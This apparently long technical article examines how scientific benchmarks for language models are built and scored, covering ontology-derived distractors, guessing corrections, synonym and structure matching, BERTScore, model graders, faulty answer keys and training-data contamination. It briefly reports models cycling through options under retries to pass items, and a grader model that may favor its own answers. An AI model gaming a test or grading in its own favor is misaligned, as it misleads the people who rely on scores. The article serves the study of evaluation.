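The pipeline made 112 questions from a small teaching ontology about pizza, 2,491 from PMDco and 15,216 from the Disease Ontology. In October 2026, Vaidya and colleagues reported results for six models, one of which they tested with reasoning on and off. The models had no tools or worked examples and had to reply with a single letter. Accuracy ranged from 41.1% (a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on PMDco) to 76.8% (GPT-5.6-sol on the pizza questions). GPT-5.6-sol also scored highest on PMDco (74.9%)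 and on the disease questions (75.3%). Turning reasoning on raised Qwen-3.8-27B's accuracy by 2.5 to 8 points.

The checks prove only that contradictions are false according to the ontology, although Vaidya and colleagues describe the distractors as formally verified to be incorrect. A weakening is true. Every grain boundary does have some crystal as a member, so that option is wrong only if "best describes" means "describes most specifically". For a lung disease, a weakening might place the disease in the respiratory system, which a doctor would hardly call an error. An option in the "not entailed" category may also be true but not recorded in the ontology.

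Contradictions make up 43.5% of the distractors for pizza, but only 1.2% for PMDco and 1.9% for diseases, the two subjects where they would matter most. This is because a reasoner can usually prove a contradiction only where curators have declared classes disjoint. The pizza ontology has 77 such declarations for 85 classes, while the Disease Ontology has 26 for 9,969. More than half of the disease distractors (52.3%) are weakenings. A low score on the disease questions therefore mostly reflects trouble picking the most specific statement or knowing what the ontology contains, and much less often accepting a false statement.

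The options may also reveal the correct answer. Since each wrong option is an altered copy of the correct one, the correct option tends to have the most in common with the others. In the grain-boundary item, three options contain "crystal" without "alloy", two contain "exactly two", and only the correct option has both features. A program could use this pattern to guess the answer without reading the question. Vaidya and colleagues compare their models with the 25% expected from random guessing, but such a program's score would be a better baseline.

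The wording is another weak point, because the reasoner checks the formulas and not the sentences that the models read. GPT-4.1 polished the sentences, and GPT-5.4 rated the finished items on a five-point scale. A materials expert also rated 20 of the PMDco items, giving them 3.33 on average against 4.0 from GPT-5.4. The two ratings of an item differed by 1.33 points on average. Vaidya and colleagues take this as support for using GPT-5.4 as a filter, but a gap that wide is more a reason to have experts read a larger sample.

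### Guessing and the position of the right option

A score on multiple-choice items includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the items and guesses blindly on the rest, with a chance g of being right. Its score is then s = k + (1 − k)g. Solving for k gives the correction for guessing:

k = (s − g) / (1 − g)

With four options, g is 0.25. GPT-5.6-sol's 75.3% on the disease questions becomes (0.753 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 67.1%. DeepSeek-R1's 41.1% on PMDco becomes 21.5%. The correction never changes the ranking of models on one test, but it affects comparisons between tests with different numbers of options. A score of 30% becomes 6.7% with four options and 22.2% with ten.

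This could partly explain the odd result on MedXpertQA. In their instructions, Yang and colleagues always ask for three distractors, which makes four options. If the original questions had ten options, correcting for guessing would turn DeepSeek-V3's rise from 21.73% to 30.09% into a fall from 13.0% to 6.8%. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B scored only 14.36% with the new options, below the 25% expected from blind guessing among four.

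The formula assumes that a model either identifies the correct answer or guesses at random among all the options, which is rarely true. A model that always rules out two wrong options out of four and guesses between the other two will score 50% on average. The correction lowers this to 33%, although the model could not narrow any question to one answer. Corrected scores can also be negative. Llama-3.2-1b scored 12.44% on MetaBench's multiple-choice items, which corrects to −16.7%. A score that far below chance suggests a cause other than guessing, such as the model often failing to reply with a letter.

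Retries make guessing much more likely to succeed. In one mode of *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026), a benchmark of long analyses of biological data, the model gets up to three attempts and is told each time whether it has failed. On a four-option question, three different guesses would succeed 75% of the time. Shaked and Nagisetty noticed models trying one option after another, and their analysis of retries excludes the 177 of 662 subtasks that have only fixed choices.

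Models may also favor one letter. If A is the right answer too often, a model that tends to choose A scores higher than it should. Shuffling the options balances the letters over a large test. In rotation, a stricter method, the benchmark maker asks each question four times, with the right option as A, B, C and D in turn, and either averages the four results or gives credit only if all four are right. A model that always answers A scores 25% under the first rule and zero under the second. Random guessing earns credit under the second rule on about one question in 256. Rotation requires four times as many model runs.

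The order of the options doesn't always affect average scores much. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the options for two models, the averages over the six question sets moved by at most 0.82 points. However, rotating the options, unlike shuffling them, can show whether a model gives the same answer to the same question when the order changes.

### Exact match, standard structures and synonyms

Open questions prevent guessing from a list, but their answers are harder to score. A scoring rule can give credit for a wrong answer (a false pass) or deny credit for a right one (a false fail).

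Exact match suits identifiers, where one wrong digit means a different molecule. Its false fails are typically right answers in another form, such as "xanthines" where the key has "trimethylxanthine". False passes are less common and occur when different things share the same answer. Theophylline and theobromine both have the formula C7H8N4O2, so a model that confuses the two still gets full credit for the formula.

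For molecular structures, it helps to standardize the SMILES strings before comparing them. Software reads each string, reconstructs the atoms and bonds, and writes them out again in a fixed order. The different strings for caffeine in ChEBI and HMDB then become identical. *ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) standardized both the replies and the key with the chemistry program RDKit, then required an exact match.

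Standardizing strings leaves open some questions about which structures count as the same. Tautomers such as 2-pyridone and 2-hydroxypyridine convert into each other in solution, and a chemist might accept either, but ordinary standardization treats them as different. The same is true of a drug and its salt, and such mismatches are the typical false fails. If the key omits the three-dimensional arrangement of the atoms, a reply that doesn't distinguish a molecule from its mirror image will match, which can produce a false pass.

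Similarly, synonym-aware matching accepts different names for the same thing. The gene CD274 is also known as PD-L1 and B7-H1, and exact matching would reject two of the three names. Shaked and Nagisetty look up each name in a reference database and compare the records. They use NCBI Gene for genes, HMDB for metabolites, and other databases for species, microRNAs and antibiotic resistance genes. These lookups are part of a set of 58 scoring programs, each for one kind of answer. The program for lists of enriched biological processes, for instance, ignores order and allows small differences in the statistics.

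A synonym missing from the database causes a false fail, and a wrong synonym causes a false pass. For instance, a program that used HMDB's synonym list would accept propoxyphene for caffeine because of the mistaken synonym there. Names shared by several records also cause false passes. Benchmark makers can reduce these errors by removing synonyms that point to more than one record and having an expert read the lists for the molecules in the answer key.

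### Programs that test a proposed design

Some tasks have too many right answers to list. To copy a stretch of DNA, for example, a biologist needs a pair of primers, short pieces of DNA that mark where the copying starts and stops, and many different pairs will work. A benchmark can score such tasks by testing the design itself. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) does this by simulating the copying reaction with the model's primers.

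*BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to whole laboratory protocols. In 50 of its tasks, the model must plan how to build a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from a supplied stock of materials. It writes the plan in a simple language with 42 operations, such as cutting DNA or joining two pieces, and a simulator carries out the steps. The plan passes if it produces, by any route, a single final product whose sequence matches the hidden target.

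The typical false pass is a plan that works in the simulator but not in the laboratory. Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator leaves out much of the variation in reagents, handling and growth. The simulator could also be too strict. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra passed 135 of 500 attempts, and primer design was the first fatal error in 246 of the 365 failures. Only laboratory tests could show whether the simulator's rules for primers are stricter than real reactions require. If they are, some of those 246 failures are false fails.

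False fails can also come from how a model formats its answer. In the benchmark's 15 other tasks, where the model must decide which DNA to build, programs check the sequences and the construction route. The team reviewed some of the failures by hand and reversed 27 results out of 600 attempts. Seventeen of those submissions passed once someone rewrote their records in the expected format without changing any values. A review like this is worth doing for any new checking program, because a strict parser can make a model look worse at biology than it is.

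### Text similarity

Free text, such as the description of a pathway, has no single correct wording, so many benchmark makers score it by its similarity to a reference text. They often use BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) developed for machine translation and image captions.

BERTScore splits both texts into tokens (words or parts of words) and uses a language model to turn each token into a list of numbers that depends on its context. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. BERTScore pairs each token in the reference with the most similar token in the reply, and the average of these similarities is the recall, R. The precision, P, is the average similarity when each token in the reply is paired with the most similar token in the reference. The final score is F = 2PR / (P + R).

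Suppose the reference is "caffeine blocks adenosine receptors" and the reply is "caffeine activates adenosine receptors". Three of the four words are the same, so each has a similarity of about 1. "Blocks" and "activates" appear in similar contexts, so their similarity might be 0.8. P, R and F are then all about 0.95, even though the reply means the opposite of the reference.

Automatic scoring can also miss wrong numbers. *FinNuE* (2025) found that, on financial text, BERTScore ranked the sentence with the largest numerical error above the one with the smallest in 8% to 17% of cases, depending on the model used to compute the score and how the errors were made.

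The other difficulty is the high floor. In theory the score can be as low as −1, but even unrelated sentences get high scores. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this happens because most of the lists of numbers in a language model point in roughly similar directions. To measure the floor, b, they averaged the scores of a million random pairs of sentences. They then rescaled each score to (F − b) / (1 − b), which is the correction for guessing with b in place of g.

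The software's page on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, gives the same example an F score of 0.959 before rescaling and 0.759 after, which implies a floor of about 0.83 for RoBERTa-large, the language model in the example. Lu and colleagues also used a RoBERTa model, without rescaling, to score MetaBench's pathway descriptions. All 25 models scored between 81.28 and 83.52 out of 100, and the lowest score came from a model with only 270 million parameters. If the floor is the same for these texts, the best descriptions were barely closer to the references than a random sentence would be. This comparison is rough because longer texts may have a different floor. Scores in such a narrow range also pull the models' averages closer together.

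Rescaling BERTScore makes the scores easier to read but leaves the ranking unchanged, so it doesn't stop wrong answers from passing. Correct answers that fail are typically much shorter than the reference or make different true points. BERTScore may be adequate for comparing translations of one sentence, but it is a poor choice for scientific text, where a single "not" or digit can decide whether the answer is right.

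### Grading by another model

A language model can instead compare the reply with the key and award points under a written rubric. It can recognize a paraphrase and notice a reversed claim. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) had models write the conclusion of a medical review from the abstracts of the studies it covered. When they reversed the claims in the abstracts, the models wrote fluent, false conclusions. A panel of three language models gave these about 1 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.55 to 3.16 for conclusions written from the true abstracts. On a sample of 20 reviews, the panel's scores correlated at 0.81 with those of nine human graders. The graders were pharmacists, biologists and holders of master's degrees with about two years of experience, so the result shows agreement with trained readers more than with senior doctors.

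The typical false pass is a confident, well-organized reply with a mistake that the grading model fails to detect. False fails often come from the rubric. Hu and colleagues had their grading model award full, partial or no credit, and allowed partial credit only if the reply used only concepts found in the question or the reference. The rule discourages padding with invented facts, but it can also penalize a correct explanation that the question writer hadn't thought of.

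Grading models also disagree with each other. Sivakumar and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to grade the written plans in ten of the tasks where a model had to decide what DNA to build. Of 142 attempts that had passed the checking programs, 34 failed on the plan. Claude Mythos 5.1 regraded the attempts of six systems. It agreed with the reported result in 89.7% of 387 cases and declined to grade another 63. Agreement was 84.4% on the nine tasks where it depended most on the written plan.

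Some agreement would occur by chance, since most attempts fail. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the same formula as the correction for guessing, where s is the observed agreement and g the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.76 overall and 0.65 on the nine tasks. The grader, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the eight systems tested, and scored highest. It may have favored its own answers, a doubt that a grader from outside the comparison would have removed. Since two models can miss the same errors, a benchmark maker who relies on a model grader should still have experts grade a sample of the replies, including some that passed.

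## Errors and gaps in the answer key

An answer key contains the mistakes in its source, such as HMDB's listing of propoxyphene as a synonym of caffeine. The key can also be wrong when the source record is correct, if the benchmark maker treats a missing fact as false, confuses two similar molecules, or uses a value that curators have since revised.

### Missing facts and false facts

Suppose a database lists five tissues where a molecule occurs, and the pancreas is not one of them. Under the closed-world reading, the list is complete, so the molecule does not occur in the pancreas. Under the open-world reading, it may occur there, because perhaps nobody has looked. The closed-world reading suits an airline's passenger list, since the airline decides who boards, but rarely a scientific database, which holds only what researchers have found and curators have entered.

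Many scoring rules still treat facts missing from a database as false. For example, when a gene's record has an empty field, Huang and colleagues count any reply except "no right answer" as a hallucination, even though they describe the missing facts as currently unknown.

Some questions have no answer. A database issues its own identifiers, so its list of them is complete, and a question about a code that HMDB has never issued is a fair test of whether a model invents facts. The closed-world reading is also safe when the question supplies all the relevant information. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an audit of a clinical-calculation benchmark, recommends keeping the questions that can't be answered from the supplied case and changing their key to "N/A".

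Distractors have the same problem. In Vaidya and colleagues' ontology pipeline, 45.7% of the distractors for diseases and 61.4% of those for materials are statements that the ontology neither supports nor rules out. Sarcoidosis, for example, often affects both the lungs and the skin. If an ontology recorded only the lungs, an option that mentioned the skin would count as wrong, even though a doctor might well choose it.

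A model's prediction can also be right but missing from the database. In *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models*, Tewari, Dahl and colleagues (2026) compared connections that models proposed with those in curated networks. They hesitate to call the extra connections false positives, because experiments may have confirmed some of them after the networks were built. If the curated connections are right, the share of predictions that match them is a lower limit on the share that are true.

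### One name, several molecules

Akhondi, Muresan and colleagues (2015), in *Ambiguity of non-systematic chemical identifiers within and between small-molecule databases*, measured how often a name is linked to more than one structure. They took brand names, generic names and research codes from eight databases in February 2013, and left out names derived from a molecule's structure. The median share of ambiguous names within a single database was 2.5%. HMDB had the highest share, at 15.2%. Its two most ambiguous names, "Triglyceride" and "Triacylglycerol", were each linked to about 14,000 compounds.

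Ambiguous names were much more common between databases. For the median pair, 40.3% of shared names were ambiguous, with a range of 17.7% to 60.2% across pairs. In many of these mismatches, the shared name refers to different forms of one molecule, such as a drug and its salt, or stereoisomers, which have the same atoms and bonds in a different three-dimensional arrangement. The table shows the percentage of shared names that were ambiguous for four pairs of databases, and the percentage that remained when Akhondi and colleagues ignored one kind of difference at a time. ChEMBL covers drug-like molecules, and DrugBank covers drugs.

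| Databases | All differences count | Ignoring salts and other fragments | Ignoring three-dimensional arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChEBI and ChEMBL | 39.5 | 22.0 | 32.6 |
| DrugBank and ChEMBL | 39.6 | 22.6 | 32.6 |
| ChEBI and HMDB | 49.6 | 47.4 | 32.3 |
| DrugBank and HMDB | 30.7 | 30.4 | 16.1 |

Salts explain much of the disagreement with ChEMBL but almost none of the disagreement with HMDB, where three-dimensional arrangement matters more. Benchmark makers who standardize structures therefore need to check which differences are common between the two databases they chose. Treating tautomers as the same molecule cut the share of ambiguous names within PubChem from 1.4% to 0.6%.

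*Consistency, Inconsistency, and Ambiguity of Metabolite Names in Biochemical Databases* (Pham, van Heck and colleagues, 2019), the analysis of 11 databases that Lu and colleagues cite, reports ambiguity rates of 1.7% for HMDB and 14.8% for ChEBI. Akhondi and colleagues found almost the reverse, with 15.2% for HMDB and 2.0% for ChEBI. The two teams used different releases and counted different names, and Akhondi and colleagues included only the ChEBI entries that curators had annotated by hand. It's unclear which of these differences matters most, so benchmark makers should measure ambiguity in the release they use instead of relying on a published rate.

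Some of the naming problems that Pham and colleagues describe would make an answer key very unreliable. In HMDB, the name "lecithin" matches 921 identifiers. In MetaCyc, a database of metabolic pathways, "H" can mean either a hydrogen ion or the amino acid histidine. Reactome gives water a separate identifier in each part of the cell, and one of its water records also includes a name that belongs to pyruvate. A program that joins records by name could therefore treat water and pyruvate as the same substance.

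A careful expert can lose points on a grounding item if the key lists only one identifier, as in the test by Lu and colleagues. Citric acid, for example, loses protons in the body and becomes citrate. Biochemists often use the two names interchangeably, but a chemical database may have separate records for them. The question should specify one record or the key should accept both, as with caffeine's two KEGG codes.

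A scoring program can compare the parts of an InChIKey separately to distinguish a reply with the wrong mirror image from one with an unrelated molecule. The first 14 characters encode which atoms are joined to which, the next block covers three-dimensional arrangement and isotopes, and the last letter shows whether protons have been added or removed.

### Releases and licences

Identifiers change over time. HMDB's codes had five digits in 2013 and now have seven, so an exact-match rule with a 2013 key would reject a reply in the current format. A compound can also have duplicate records. In the 2013 release, the antibiotic ofloxacin had two, HMDB01929 and HMDB15296. Curators merge duplicates under one main identifier and withdraw records that turn out to be mistaken.

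The facts in a record also change. For example, a gene with a provisional LOC name may later get a standard symbol. A model with up-to-date knowledge would then fail an item that has the old name as its key.

Each item should come with the database's name and release number, the record's identifier, the field, and the date of download. Anyone who suspects a wrong key can then check whether the database was wrong at the time or has changed since. The date of the model's test also matters, because a newer model may have learned a newer value.

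Publishing a benchmark also means republishing parts of its source databases, and a licence to use a database for research doesn't always allow this. Akhondi and colleagues published online the names they had extracted from every database except ChemSpider, which is commercial. Lu and colleagues posted items derived from HMDB and KEGG on Hugging Face, a public site for datasets and models. Benchmark makers should check each database's current terms before publishing, especially those on redistribution and commercial use. If the terms forbid republication, they may still be able to publish the program that builds the items, for users to run on their own copy of the same release.

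### How often audits find wrong keys

A wrong key can be obvious. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) gives an example from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. The question asks for a biotic (living) factor that could affect a population's growth. The answer marked correct is the destruction of the ozone layer, but the right answer is a sudden drop in the supply of animals for food.

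The best-known audit in biology and chemistry examined Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions that experts wrote for many subjects. In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used human reviewers and AI to check the biology and chemistry answers against published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse found about 29% of them incorrect or misleading and released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

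The benchmark's makers replied with lower figures in a revised version of their paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They put expert disagreement with the key at 15.4% overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed. Part of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how much disagreement an auditor requires. In the original review, reviewers did not have to verify an answer fully if this would take more than five minutes. The makers have since offered rewards for reports of errors and started HLE-Rolling, a version that they can keep revising.

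In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. Some corrections changed only the explanation that accompanies the answer, so not all 1,143 corrected questions had a wrong answer key. In one chemistry question, the molecular masses were inconsistent, so no answer could satisfy all the conditions.

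These corrections raised models' scores and changed which model led on the revised questions. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro's score on the text-only questions rose from 40.4% to 48.2%, and GPT-5.2's from 33.4% to 43.3%. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, Gemini 3 Pro led 19.0% to 14.4% before the corrections, but GPT-5.2 led 52.5% to 48.9% afterwards. The corrected keys may lean toward answers that models tend to give, because Zhai and colleagues used several models' answers as evidence about which keys were wrong, although experts made the final decisions.

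These error rates may not apply to items built from databases, which are usually simpler questions with different faults.

### What a 5% error rate does to scores

Suppose a test has 1,000 multiple-choice items, each with one true answer, and the key is wrong on 50 of them. A model that gives the true answer every time loses those 50 points and scores 95%. The table compares it with model A, which makes 10 mistakes on the 950 correctly keyed items, and model B, which makes 30.

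| Model | Right on the 950 sound items | Matches with the 50 wrong keys | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 950 | 0 | 95.0% |
| A | 940 | 0 | 94.0% |
| B | 920 | 0 | 92.0% |
| B, with 20 of the database's errors learned | 920 | 20 | 94.0% |
| B, with 30 of the database's errors learned | 920 | 30 | 95.0% |

Suppose a test of 1,000 items has 50 wrong keys, and that model A makes 10 mistakes on the other items while model B makes 30. A model that answered every item correctly would score 95%, and any higher score would require matching some of the wrong keys. If neither A nor B matches any, A scores 94% and B scores 92%. B appears to fail only a third more often than A (80 items against 60), although it makes three times as many mistakes. If B has learned 20 of the database's errors, perhaps from the database itself, it ties with A. If it has learned 30, it beats A and ties with the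 perfect model. A two-point gap between strong models therefore can't show which is better unless the benchmark maker knows which keys are wrong.

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, September 2026) tested 14 models on medical questions, and the two best both scored 94.7% on MedQA. If 5% of the answers in MedQA's key were wrong, those errors could explain nearly all of the two models' failures.

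### Finding and repairing wrong keys

A benchmark maker can prevent many errors by using a fact only if two databases agree on it. If each database is wrong 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.25% of facts. But databases often copy from each other, and a copied error passes the check. The rule would also reject 40% of shared names for the median pair of databases in the study by Akhondi and colleagues, unless the benchmark maker first decided which differences in structure to ignore.

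Once models have taken the test, experts can review the items that strong models fail. *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on a set of 380 multiple-choice questions in bioengineering. Ye and colleagues mixed the 20 questions that were hardest for models with the 20 easiest, and gave them to experts from other research groups without saying which were which. The experts wanted to change or remove 16 of the hardest questions and 5 of the easiest. Ye and colleagues withheld all 21 and recalculated the scores on the remaining 359, though the experts had not reviewed 340 of those.

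Reviewers need to separate the causes of failures, because only the model's own errors are evidence about its ability. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts failures into model errors, grader errors (the scoring program rejects a correct reply) and benchmark errors. A question that leaves out a necessary assumption counts as a benchmark error if the reader can't infer what was meant.

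When there are too many failures to review, patterns in the replies can show which to review first. Nananukul and Kejriwal flagged questions that all 12 of their main models missed and on which at least eight chose the same wrong option. Such agreement is a good reason to check the key, but not to change it automatically, because models with similar training can share a mistake. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method that estimates question difficulty and model ability together. Across seven benchmarks and 114 models, 81% of the items it flagged were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

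Reviewing only failures misses the wrong keys that models match. In the example above, a review of model B's failures would never find the 20 database errors that the model had learned. Reviewing only failures also can't give an error rate for the whole benchmark. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a test on long documents, acknowledges that its own corrections have this limit. Experts should therefore also check a random sample of items, including ones that every model passed.

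Corrections help only if other people can find them. The item response study traced some wrong keys to errors that newer benchmarks had copied from older datasets. The release of *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* includes the corrected file, the original file, a record of each change and a version number. About 95 disputed answers remain unchanged because the reviewers could not prove them wrong, but the release lists them so that users can decide for themselves. If benchmark makers also keep the models' replies, they can rescore them when a key changes and need to rerun the models only on questions whose wording has changed.

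## Training-data contamination and the controls against it

A model can score well on a sound benchmark because the answers were in its training data. How much this matters depends on which benchmark material was in that data and what the benchmark maker wants to claim.

### Three kinds of exposure

A model's training data may include the source record. Nearly every language model has been trained on text about caffeine, and some developers train on database records directly. *TheBioCollection* (2026), for example, describes a training corpus that includes records of molecules, proteins and genomes. This exposure is legitimate for a test of recall, because a model can hardly name the tissues that contain a molecule unless that information was in its training data. It becomes a problem when the benchmark maker claims that the model reasoned its way to the answer. A model that names paraxanthine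 as the product of CYP1A2 acting on caffeine may have inferred this from the structures or reproduced a sentence from HMDB.

A model may also have trained on the benchmark items and their answers. MetaBench's items are on a public website, and a model trained on them could learn that HMDB0010090 matches C00626 without learning anything about other molecules. The score on the 1,000 grounding items is supposed to represent all 130,005 entries in the mapping table, but if the model has memorized those items, its score is no evidence of how it would do on the rest.

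Finished benchmark questions do get into training data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the models' developers checked the data for the later stages of training against 30 benchmarks. They removed 20,671 samples, which matched 1,808 questions (6.0%) in 22 of the benchmarks. If a model would otherwise get 70% of the matched questions right, memorizing them all would raise its score across all the questions by 1.8 percentage points. The gain could be much larger on a benchmark with many matches.

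Finally, a model with web access may find the answer during the test. Looking up a molecule in KEGG is a fair way to answer a lookup question, but copying the answer from the benchmark's own file is not.

| What the model saw | Claim this undermines | Claim that can still hold |
|---|---|---|
| The source record, in training | The model worked out the answer | The model knows the fact |
| The finished item and its answer, in training | The score applies to the rest of the database | The model can answer these particular items |
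| The posted answer, during the test | The model can find the fact in scientific sources | The model can find an answer that somebody has posted |

### Held-out sets, marker strings and filters

A held-out set keeps finished benchmark items out of training data as long as it stays private, but it doesn't keep out the source material behind them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, recommends that every new benchmark have a held-out set. It also recommends testing for contamination and checking whether the source material is in common training data.

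If the maker of a benchmark built from a database publishes the program, the database release and the random seed (the number that determines which records the program draws), anyone can rebuild the private items. The seed therefore has to stay secret. A developer could still raise a model's score on the private items by training it on all 130,005 entries in the mapping table, but the higher score would be legitimate because the model would have learned the mapping.

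Private items can also leak through testing, since a company that hosts a model receives every question sent to it. In *First, do NOHARM*, a study that tested medical AI tools for harmful advice, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked the makers of search-based tools for connections that retain no data. Outsiders also can't check private items for wrong answers in the answer key, so a private set needs a more careful expert review than a public one.

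A marker string, often called a canary string, is a long random code that the benchmark maker puts in every released file. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. If a model can complete the code from its first half, it was almost certainly trained on one of the files. The marker fails when someone copies an item into a forum post or a new dataset without the code, or when a developer doesn't filter for it.

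Developers can also search the training data for the benchmark items themselves. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a scan for runs of eight tokens shared by a training document and a benchmark item. The highest contamination rate in any part of the training data was 0.026% of documents. The scan can't find paraphrased or translated items. Database items are probably even harder to detect this way, because most of the words in a question like "What is the taxonomy class of prostaglandin E1?" come from the template, and the part that identifies the item may be shorter than eight tokens.

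Chemical structures allow a better comparison than text. *oMeBench* (2025), a benchmark on how organic reactions proceed, has separate training and test sets. It standardized the SMILES strings of the reactions and removed exact matches from the training set. It then represented each reaction as 2,048 yes/no features that record which small fragments it contains. The similarity of two reactions is the number of features they share divided by the number found in either. The closest pair across the two sets scored 0.797, and the molecules in it differed by a group of one carbon and three fluorine atoms. Deciding whether such a pair is a near-duplicate takes chemical judgment. The check covers only the benchmark's own training set, so a model may have been trained on the same reactions from other sources.

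### Items from newer records

Another control is to use facts that nobody had published when the model was trained. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?*, built DBench-Bio, a biology benchmark with new items every month. They collect abstracts that leading journals in 12 subfields published after the model under test was released. The release date is a safer limit than the training cutoff, which relies on the developer's statement of when the training data end.

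A language model turns each abstract into one question and answer. A second language-model step then rates the pair from 1 to 5 on relevance, clarity and whether it concerns the paper's main finding. A pair must score at least 4 for relevance and 5 for the other two. Some of the tested systems could search PubMed, but only for older papers. For the December 2025 items, they could search only papers dated before November 30.

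One weakness of relying on journal publication dates is that biologists often post a preprint months before the journal version, and a model may have been trained on it. Even a question about a new experiment may have a well-known answer. For example, one item asks how melatonin reduces inflammation in astrocytes, a type of brain cell, and a model could answer it partly from older papers on melatonin.

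A low score on DBench-Bio also doesn't show that high scores on other benchmarks came from contamination. Reasoning models scored above 90% on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, an older general benchmark, but did poorly on DBench-Bio. Yang and colleagues suggest that contamination may have inflated the MMLU-Pro scores, but the two tests differ in much more than date. One DBench-Bio question asks how the compound brusatol slows stomach cancer, and the answer key names a particular enzyme and a chain of further effects. A model replied with several other plausible mechanisms. Even an expert would have trouble choosing the right mechanism without seeing the experiment.

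Database makers date their records, so the same control works for tables. *LiveProteinBench* (2025) uses proteins that UniProt, a protein database, first released after January 1, 2025, and checks those dates against the publication dates of the related papers. This check is important because a new record can contain an old fact. For example, a curator may add a molecule to ChEBI this month from a 1985 paper.

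New records may also resemble old ones. *VibeProteinBench* (2026) includes pairs of bound proteins if at least one of the two was registered after September 1, 2025, so the other may have been in a model's training data. *Ruby* (2026), a paper on a model that predicts how strongly molecules bind to proteins, notes that a benchmark released after the training cutoff may cover proteins or compounds that researchers had already measured. The developers of Boltz-2, a rival model, removed training proteins that were at least 90% identical to test proteins over part of their length, but they exempted one benchmark because its data came out after training. Applying both the date rule and the similarity rule would have been safer.

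An item that is new for one model may be in the next model's training data, so the benchmark maker has to keep replacing items, which makes scores from different months hard to compare. If the older models are still available, the benchmark maker can solve this by running every model on the same recent set.

### What a drop after the cutoff means

Many researchers look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff. They take a drop after the cutoff as evidence that the model had seen the older items. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) showed that the result of this comparison depends heavily on how the questions are written.

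Researchers collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period and had the language model o4-mini write questions that needed several steps of reasoning. After filtering, 1,643 questions remained. Eight models scored an average of 2.19 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after the models' training cutoffs than on questions from earlier papers (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78). In physics, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 33.3% on questions from the earlier papers and 39.2% on questions from the later ones.

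Zhang and colleagues also made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of such papers. On papers from an earlier study, the accuracy of three models dropped by 3.5 to 5.3 points after the cutoff. On 400 of the newly collected papers, the accuracy of three other models dropped by only 0.7 to 2.3 points, and one of those models improved slightly on a measure of word overlap. The contrast with the reasoning questions is fairly clear, but the drops are small.

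The same thing happened with other material. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear drop on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, but no longer did after o4-mini rewrote the problems without changing the solutions. On multiple-choice questions about news events from Wikipedia, rewriting shrank GPT-4o-mini's drop from 7.59 to 4.99 points and turned GPT-4's 1.04-point drop into a 2.81-point gain.

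The absence of a drop therefore doesn't rule out exposure. Zhang and colleagues showed this with OLMo2-7B, a model whose training data are public. They chose 40 papers from those data and estimated which training documents most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first out of 10,000 documents for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the reasoning questions.

A drop doesn't prove that the model saw the benchmark questions themselves either. The fill-in-the-blank questions were new, so no model could have trained on them. The drop most likely reflects knowledge of the papers, which is legitimate in a test of recall. Differences in difficulty between earlier and later questions can also create or hide a drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more of the recent papers may be trivial, which would make the later questions easier.

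Template questions about a single database field test recall more than reasoning. Accuracy on these questions should drop for entries published after a model's training cutoff, because the model can't recall facts that weren't in its training data. The size of the drop indicates how much the score depends on training on the source, but not whether the training data also included the benchmark.

### Generated cases

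A program can also create new test questions. It might generate a random molecule that obeys the rules of chemistry, write a question about how many rings the molecule has, given its SMILES string, and compute the answer. The chemistry benchmark ChemIQ uses generated questions of this kind. Using a new random seed for every test produces different questions, so memorizing old ones doesn't help.

Generating new test cases works only if the answer follows from the question. A program can invent a molecule and count its rings, but it can't work out which tissue the molecule occurs in. Generated cases can therefore test reasoning about structures, sequences or a supplied pathway, but not knowledge of the database.

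A developer can still use the generator to produce a million questions and train a model on them. The model may then learn a method that works only for this kind of question. A benchmark that varies the form of the question as well as the molecule would reveal this, for instance by asking which atoms belong to a ring instead of how many rings there are.

### Why obscure records are a poor control

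DbQA2, the part of LABBench2 on finding facts in databases, lowers the risk of contamination by using obscure data. A model is less likely to have seen a record, or discussions that quote it, in training if few people have written about it. But the whole table may still be in the model's training data, and once a benchmark item is public, it can leak into training data as easily as an item about a famous record.

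The larger problem is that obscure records also tend to be harder. GPT-oss-20b, for example, did much worse on obscure molecules than on well-known ones. Exposure to the items in training could explain this gap, but so could differences in what the model knows about the molecules or in how much their names reveal.

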